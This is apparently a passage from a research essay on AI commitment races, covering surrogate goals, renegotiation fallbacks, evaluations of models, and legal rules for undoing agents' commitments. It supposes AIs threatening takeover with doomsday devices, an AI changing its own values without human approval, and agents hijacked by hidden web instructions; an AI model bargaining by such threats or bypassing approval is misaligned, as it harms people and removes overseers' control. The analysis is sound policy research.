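The sixth premise of the race argument was that a rule requiring agents to be able to withdraw from their commitments can be enforced and does more good than harm. Boomerang's trouble with outside commitments suggests that enforcement would be difficult. Even a mandate that everyone obeyed would do some harm, because agents can also use binding commitments to cooperate or make their conflicts less destructive.

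### Cooperating only with agents that must cooperate

Suppose Ada and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs (Ada's first):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ada betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Betraying pays better whatever the other player does, so both get 1, although both could have had 3.

They can escape this if each leaves the choice to a computer program that reads the other's program before it acts. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe one such program, devised by McAfee, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. The table shows what Ada would get from three programs she might choose.

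| Ada's program | Ben's always cooperates | Ben's always betrays | Ben's cooperates only with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always betrays | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates only with a copy | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The bottom row is never worse for Ada than the other two. If both players choose this program, each gets 3, and neither can gain by switching. They also have no reason to hurry, because the promise does nothing until the other side has made it too.

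Now suppose a mandate lets Ada withdraw her promise after Ben has acted. If he has cooperated, she gets 5 instead of 3 by withdrawing. Ben can foresee this, so he betrays her, and both get 1 again.

The serious threat to this kind of promise is a free right to withdraw once the other side has done its part. Other rights of withdrawal do much less harm. If Ada may withdraw only before either of them acts, she has no reason to do so as long as Ben would hear about it in time, because he would then betray her too and she would get 1 instead of 3. A withdrawal fee of more than 2 would also keep her to her promise. An overseer who could step in after Ben has cooperated would do little damage if this happened rarely. If Ada's overseer made her betray Ben one time in twenty, he would still average 2.85 by cooperating.

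A mandate with such a right would also affect agents it didn't cover. If it applies only to Ben, Ada's program detects that nothing holds him to his promise, so it betrays him. Both get 1, even though no rule limits what Ada can promise.

### Aiming threats at a harmless target

A promise to cooperate doesn't settle a dispute between bargainers who want different outcomes. Safe Pareto improvements are meant for such disputes. They leave every side at least as well off as it would have been under the original strategies, whatever those were. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda lists surrogate goals and renegotiation as the two main kinds.

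A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals using the example of Bob, a business owner who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead.

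Suppose the agent gives in to such threats 60 percent of the time, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Without the surrogate goal, Alice carries out her threat the other 40 percent of the time, so the advertisements cost Bob an average of $400 per threat. If she threatens to burn money instead, he loses nothing when she carries it out. Alice is as likely as before to get what she wants, and being refused still costs her $100.

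As it stands, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money. The Center therefore suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to the harmless threat, for example by having it give in as readily to a threat to burn $99 as to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. If Alice doubts that the agent cares about burnt money, a larger discount could compensate her for the risk. Bob could instead make his agent resist ordinary threats more firmly. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an incompetent Alice might overlook the surrogate goal and threaten to run the advertisements anyway, and that the agent would then refuse more often than Bob would like.

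Bob's alternatives to a surrogate goal have their own drawbacks. Unlike a surrogate goal, a policy of never giving in would hurt Alice. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but to know how much to offer, he would have to guess how she would otherwise have bargained.

The surrogate goal has to be binding. Once Alice has threatened to burn $100, Bob would like his agent to stop caring about the threat, because burning the money doesn't harm him. If he could remove the goal at that point, Alice would expect him to do so and would threaten the advertisements instead.

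### Keeping the demands but changing the fight

In the Center's example of renegotiation, two AIs are deciding what values to give a successor. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. One, Fair, plans to demand 50 percent of the successor's values. The other, Hawk, plans to demand 80 percent and to trigger a doomsday device if refused. The names are the agenda's labels for the two strategies. Together the AIs demand 130 percent, so Hawk triggers the device.

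A renegotiation program keeps the original demand but adds a fallback. Fair still asks for 50 percent and Hawk for 80. But if the talks fail and each sees that the other has a renegotiation program, both propose attempting a takeover without doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, they do that instead. Against an agent without such a program, each acts as it originally planned.

The takeover attempts may still be terrible, but both AIs prefer them to the device. In another version, the two sides simulate a war instead of fighting one, and both promise to accept the result. The Center mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

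The Nash AI and the Kalai AI could likewise keep demanding 50 and 66⅔ of the 100 hours, but agree that if they deadlock, they will leave the computers idle instead of going to war. They would waste the hours but avoid the war, without either AI changing its mind about which division is fair.

The promise not to use the device has to bind when talks fail. If Hawk could withdraw the promise then, it could threaten Fair with the device again. The demands don't have to bind, because if Hawk lowers its demand to 50 percent, the two have a deal and don't need the fallback. A mandate could therefore make the demands revocable and still allow the arrangement, as long as it exempted the fallback.

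### Would a softer landing encourage recklessness?

Like Clippy with Friendly, Fair has to worry that Hawk will demand more because failure would be less bad. A version of Chicken shows how serious this can be. Suppose Ada and Ben install a device that stops both cars if both drivers dare, so that each loses 10 instead of the 100 they would lose in a crash. If each still dares one time in ten, each driver's average loss from both daring falls from 1 to 0.1.

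But if Ben dares, Ada now loses 10 whatever she does, and if he swerves, she still does better by daring. The same is true for Ben, so both dare every time and each lose 10, ten times their average loss before they installed the device.

The Center compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to accept a fallback only if accepting it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and it is considering two ways to define this condition:

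- Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't joined.
- Under foreknowledge independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join.

An agent could meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most of them to have a fallback, even though it would ask for only 50 percent from an agent it knew had none. A driver who always dares because most other cars have the stopping device would also meet only the first condition, and would crash into every driver who also dares but has no device. The Center hasn't established whether the second condition is necessary.

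DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when each side would choose to join for its own benefit. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners at one of three times. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third, an obvious fallback, is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, the owners don't meet and both get nothing.

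Most disputes have many possible fallbacks, and the two sides may disagree about those too. So each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both programs return to their original strategies. Under certain assumptions, neither side loses by adding fallbacks that give the other side no more than it would get by fully conceding. If both sides add them, each gets at least what it would get by fully conceding. In the scheduling example, each owner gets at least 1.

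This guarantee helps only when a fight is worse than conceding everything, as it is with Hawk's doomsday device. When two AIs divide 100 points and a fight leaves both with nothing, the guarantee adds nothing, because an AI that concedes everything also gets nothing.

The assumptions are also demanding. The programs must be able to read one another exactly, including what each would have done in situations that never arose. They must commit independently, so that neither can influence the other by moving first. This assumption fits a commitment race poorly, although the Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need it. Each side must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

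This last assumption rests on an agent's ability to restrict its fallback to those who don't bargain harder because of it. But the Center admits that agents might judge one another more crudely, for example by whether they use safe Pareto improvements at all. It also says that one of the algorithms in the 2024 paper needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. That leaves the other side with little to lose by being more aggressive, which was also the problem with the drivers who had the stopping device.

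### Too early, too late or forbidden

The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to. It worries mainly that someone will rule them out first by mistake. For example, Hawk might bind a successor to trigger the device after any refusal, with no exception for agents that renegotiate. A mandate would help here, because Hawk could replace a revocable commitment after learning about fallbacks.

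But agents can also commit too late. If it turns out to be harder to get an agent to join once it has committed, whoever moves second may miss the chance. Surrogate goals may only work if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already cares about the harmless target has a reason to avoid provoking threats. If it sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, it knows that future threats will be aimed at something it doesn't yet care about, so it has little reason to be careful. The Center therefore warns that efforts to stop AIs from committing hastily could also delay useful commitments too long.

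A rule written for another purpose could do similar damage. In the Center's example, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult a human.

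The example is extreme, but the same difficulty could arise whenever overseers can't answer in time. The Center thinks its exception would add very little risk that the AI ends up with bad values. That seems optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether the new goal was a genuine surrogate and whether any human was available. An AI that already had bad values could abuse both judgments.

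Whether a revocability mandate would run into this problem depends on how its drafters defined a commitment. The Center's definition includes changes to an agent's values, so a mandate that used that definition would also make surrogate goals revocable.

### What current models can do

The Center plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. It would check whether models recommend irrevocable commitments incompatible with these arrangements, including when a user asks for one, and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment when they have the time and tools. The Center also wants to know whether models can recognise a safe Pareto improvement and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. It would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that appoint subagents.

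DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes how to begin this work and roughly which failures are clear enough to count. The evidence in the agenda is only anecdotal. DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material. In a 2026 announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that a total of about two and a half full-time workers were working on the subject.

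More is known about whether developers can give a model a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn an equal amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. One was further training on example responses, which was tested only with GPT-3.5. The other divided the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original.

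The study also tested whether the methods made burning money affect the models' choices when nobody had made a threat. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The trained models' choices changed by about 9 points.

These results are encouraging, but the models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The experiment tested how the target responded, but not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and direct threats at it. With the three-prompt method, the goal exists only in code around the model, which the developer could delete at any time. Threateners would have to believe that the developer wouldn't delete it.

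### A narrower rule

A mandate could allow these arrangements by covering only unconditional demands and threats. Agents could still make irrevocable promises that depended on a matching promise from the other side, provided the other side could verify them.

| Commitment | Blanket mandate | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding 60 percent whatever the other side does | Revocable | Revocable |
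| Triggering a doomsday device if refused | Revocable | Revocable |
| Cooperating only with agents that must cooperate | Revocable | May bind |
| Replacing the device with a less destructive contest | Revocable | May bind |
| Adopting a surrogate goal | Revocable | Unclear |
| Refusing greedy demands | Revocable | Unclear |

Surrogate goals don't fit neatly because an agent can adopt one without any matching promise. Refusing greedy demands raises the problem mentioned earlier, that an agent refusing anything below $6 is also demanding $6.

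Whether a commitment is conditional doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to bind, because threats are conditional too. They take effect only if the other side refuses. In the scheduling example, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program that gives way to an opponent that always insists on its own favourite slot, but demands its owner's favourite slot from everyone else. This program is conditional and easy to verify, but if both assistants use it, they fail to schedule a meeting.

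A better test might be whether a commitment could leave the other side worse off than if the agent had made none. Ada's promise in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test because, if Ben doesn't join, she betrays him, as she would have done anyway. A commitment to fight anyone who refuses a demand for 60 percent usually fails it.

Agents could try to manipulate this test by changing what would happen without the commitment. Hawk's promise not to use its doomsday device helps Fair if the device already exists. But if Hawk built the device to win concessions for promising not to use it, the promise is part of a threat. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to find out why Hawk built it.

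On a platform where agents submit programs, the operator could avoid many such judgments by publishing a few approved templates and letting only those bind. Checking whether a program matches a template is easy to automate. But the operator couldn't tell from a renegotiation program whether the owner had raised its demand because of the fallback. The developer might know more, but would have a reason to deny it.

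Promises in ordinary language are harder to sort, and a platform might use language models to do it. The success of the three-prompt method suggests that models can recognise a particular kind of threat once it is explained to them. But in early trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Some also took "burning money" to mean wasting it until the instructions said it was literal. The threats in these scenarios were explicit, whereas agents under a narrower rule would have a reason to disguise threats as promises.

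A surrogate goal need not appear in any contract or message, so only the developer or an inspector with access to the agent could verify it. They would have to confirm that the agent cared about the harmless target when somebody threatened it and otherwise behaved as before. They would also have to make sure nobody could quietly remove the goal after a threat arrived.

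## Existing rules for undoing what an AI agent has agreed to

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI made its Dots assistants available on its $20-a-month plan and, for the first time, in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts its user has connected, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's rival assistant, Muse, already phones insurance companies to haggle on its users' behalf, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (2026).

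Users will sometimes want to get out of agreements their AI agents have made. The rules and proposals that would let them do so deal mainly with mistakes, fraud and manipulation, which would be problems even without commitment races.

### Rollbacks and commitment devices

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends building tools that undo agents' actions and tools that hold agents to their promises. It compares these tools to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without changing the drivers.

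A rollback voids or reverses an agent's action. Chan and colleagues want rollbacks mainly because agents malfunction and attackers hijack them. For example, an agent might pay the wrong person or pass on text that takes control of the agents that read it. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts.

Rollbacks can't undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot. Online shops may resist them because they can't predict demand if customers cancel orders at widely varying rates. Rollbacks also create moral hazard, since developers have less reason to build good safeguards, and users less reason to watch their agents, if someone else will undo the agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks as a kind of insurance, with premiums and deductibles.

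They recommend commitment devices because rational parties often fail to cooperate when they can't make credible promises. One such device is escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have done what they agreed to do. Another is the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, often on a blockchain. Agents that run AI companies might use these devices to promise not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, if others promise the same.

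These devices can also fail. A smart contract about a building needs a reliable source of information about the building. If the commitment exists only in the agent's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), the user can escape it by shutting the agent down. An agent that misunderstands its user may also commit money to a project the user doesn't support.

In that last case the two recommendations conflict, because the user would want a rollback but the other side may already have relied on the money. Chan and colleagues separate the question of when to undo a decision from the work of building the means to undo it, and they leave open when the law should enforce commitments between agents.

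They do give one example that combines the two. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that an independent third party will reverse the deal if it finds that one agent "jailbroke" the other, meaning it manipulated the other into ignoring its instructions.

A simple example suggests that letting only a third party cancel could work. Suppose Ben's agent agrees to do custom work for Ada's agent for $1,000, and the work costs Ben $800. If Ada can cancel freely after receiving the work, she can keep it and take her money back, so Ben should refuse the deal. If only the third party can cancel, Ben gains on average as long as it reverses fewer than one honest deal in five. If it wrongly reverses one in fifty, his average profit falls from $200 to $180.

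The third party would have to distinguish manipulation from hard bargaining, which may be difficult. Whoever does badly in a negotiation has a reason to say the other side cheated. If the third party believed most such complaints, the arrangement would become a right to withdraw at will.

Chan and colleagues consider rollbacks most useful against misuse and misalignment, and commitment devices most important for avoiding failures of cooperation between agents. Cooperation failures are the closest of these problems to a commitment race, and for them they recommend helping agents bind themselves, which a revocability mandate would restrict. This isn't strong evidence against a mandate, because the failures they have in mind come from agents that can't make credible promises. In a commitment race, agents make credible demands that clash, and better commitment devices could make those clashes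 worse.

### A stop function that needs two signatures

European Union law already requires a way to stop some automated agreements. Article 36 of the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. As quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, it requires vendors to ensure that "a mechanism exists to terminate the continued execution of transactions". If there is no vendor, the duty falls on whoever deploys such contracts for others as part of their business.

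Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act* calls this requirement a "kill switch". Vendors must assess for themselves whether their contracts comply, then formally declare that they do. The wording of the Article suggests that lawmakers were mainly worried about contracts that execute by accident. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *smart contract* gives a broader aim for the requirements as a whole, which is to help smart contracts from different fields work together.

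The law doesn't give either side the right to withdraw on its own. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says that the requirement "implies mutual consent by the parties", in the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. A company that regretted a deal would therefore need the other company's agreement to stop it. The law requires a mechanism for ending further transactions, not for reversing those that have already happened.

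A release that needs both signatures would reduce the advantage of moving first in a commitment race. Suppose Ada has thrown out her steering wheel and Ben throws out his too. A mechanic can refit both wheels, but only if both drivers agree. Both should agree, because otherwise they will crash and each lose 100. If they then play the ordinary game, each loses about 1 on average. Ben therefore does better by copying Ada than by giving way, which would lose him 10, so Ada gains little by going first.

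This works only if neither driver can commit to withholding consent. If Ada could bind herself to refuse unless Ben promised to swerve, the two would race to make that commitment instead. Article 36 wouldn't stop them, because it applies to agreements two parties have already made, not to demands one side makes alone.

The requirement may not last long. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would remove the rules on smart contracts, as Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 29 May, the Council's presidency also proposed eliminating Article 36. It gave several reasons:

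- No agreed technical standards exist, and key terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions.
- Public blockchains rest on records that nobody can alter, which may be incompatible with a requirement for safe termination.
- Companies don't know how to carry out the required assessment, so it could become a disproportionate burden.

The Council's text was still open to negotiation in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament must also approve any repeal, and Article 36 remains in force until a new law removes it.

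The presidency's reasons bear on the sixth premise of the race argument, that somebody can enforce a revocability mandate at an acceptable cost. The technical objection seems the weaker one. A programmer can write a stop function into a contract before putting it on a blockchain, but somebody then has to control that function, and many people use blockchains so that nobody has such control. The complaint about vague terms is more serious. Article 36 covers only one kind of agreement, and companies still couldn't tell what it required. A mandate covering everything that might count as an AI agent's commitment would have to define far more.

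### When the order was a mistake

Older rules on contracts and payments let people out of some automated deals. Chan and colleagues mention one, the US law that allows customers to dispute fraudulent card payments.

| Rule | Who can cancel | Until when | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted | A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct it | The person must give notice promptly after learning of the error and must not have benefited from what they received | Slips such as typing the wrong quantity |
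| US rules on credit card bills | The cardholder | 60 days after the card issuer sends the first bill showing the charge | Fraud and billing errors |
| EU rules on buying at a distance | The consumer, without giving a reason | Usually 14 days after the goods arrive | The buyer couldn't inspect the goods beforehand |

The American rule on errors fits AI agents badly. It protects someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated order page. But if the customer's own agent orders 100 by mistake, the rule may not apply, because the person didn't make the error. Under the same model law, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The customer may therefore be bound unless the ordinary law of mistake applies.

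The rules for card disputes have a similar gap. A bank will usually refund a payment made by a thief. It may be less willing to refund a foolish purchase made by an agent, because the customer gave the agent access to the card and so arguably authorised the purchase.

The EU's right of withdrawal is more useful here because the consumer doesn't have to show that anything went wrong. If a Dot overpays for a bicycle, its user can generally send the bicycle back. Only the consumer has this right, so the shop can't use it to escape a price that its own agent set too low. The right also has many exceptions, including goods made to order and hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

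### Asking before acting

Developers also try to prevent bad deals. Dots ask for approval before they take sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. The user can therefore veto an action, but only before approving it.

OpenAI (2025) explained the reasons for such checks in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it has since revised. An agent may misunderstand what its user wants, follow malicious instructions hidden in a website, or understand the task but carry it out badly. OpenAI's remedies include asking clarifying questions and limiting side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also calls for limiting side effects when agents have to fill in the details of a task themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise asks for special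 caution before destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone.

Human checks work only if people do them carefully. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore approval requests that are too frequent or complicated, and that they tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Companies may also be reluctant to let users restrict activities that make the company money, such as purchases.

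Approval rules can also make agents firmer bargainers, although they are designed to keep people in control. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500 on a sofa without asking, then goes to sleep. A seller who needs an answer tonight can take $500 or lose the sale. The agent is in the same position as Schelling's buyer, whose board of directors couldn't meet again for months. Nobody introduced the spending limit to win concessions, but it works as a commitment, at least while the seller can't reach the user.

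### Cancelling a deal and withdrawing a demand

These grounds for revocability don't depend on the first three premises of the race argument. Even if Yudkowsky is right that sensible agents never race, people would still need a way to recover money an agent had sent to a fraudster. Rollbacks also help against malfunction even if few people adopt them, as Chan and colleagues point out. A ban on binding commitments, by contrast, puts the agents it covers at a disadvantage against those it doesn't.

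But most of these rules undo deals, while a commitment race goes wrong when the agents can't reach one. When two AIs have each locked in a demand for 60 percent, there is no purchase to return or payment to reverse. A refund would matter only if an agent had backed its demand with money, for instance with a deposit that it would lose if it accepted less.

Even then, the reason for the refund would have to be one the rules cover. If the agent placed the deposit because it misread its instructions, or because an attacker had hijacked it, its user would have a good argument for getting the money back. If the agent placed the deposit deliberately, as part of a strategy its user had approved, the deposit was a bad gamble, not an error or a fraud. The agents in Kokotajlo's argument mostly make gambles of this sort, although the younger ones may also overlook things that a court or an arbitrator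 would call a mistake.

Fear of losing control over AI supports a broader power to undo commitments, one that doesn't require anybody to prove an error. If people should always be able to stop an agent, they should be able to stop it from carrying out a threat, however carefully the agent planned it. Shutting the agent down may be enough if the agent has to carry out the threat itself, but not if it has handed the job to a smart contract, which will keep running without it. To keep control, people would also need a way to stop devices that the agent has set up elsewhere. Article 36 requires something similar for data sharing, but an overseer couldn't rely on it in an emergency if using it required the other side's consent.

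This argument supports giving a person the power to revoke an agent's commitments. Letting the agent withdraw whenever it thinks best would give it more freedom without giving anyone more control over it. It could also create a new weakness, since language models often drop promises when told to by someone who has no authority to release them from those promises. And an agent that can always withdraw can't make the binding promises that allow wary agents to cooperate.

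A rarely used power to cancel would do those promises little harm. To keep its use rare, the contracts would have to prevent Ada from cancelling her agent's deals just because she had found a better offer. They would need to state the permitted reasons for cancelling and name someone other than Ada to judge whether those reasons applied. A power to stop a threat doesn't need such conditions, because the person threatened doesn't want the threat carried out.
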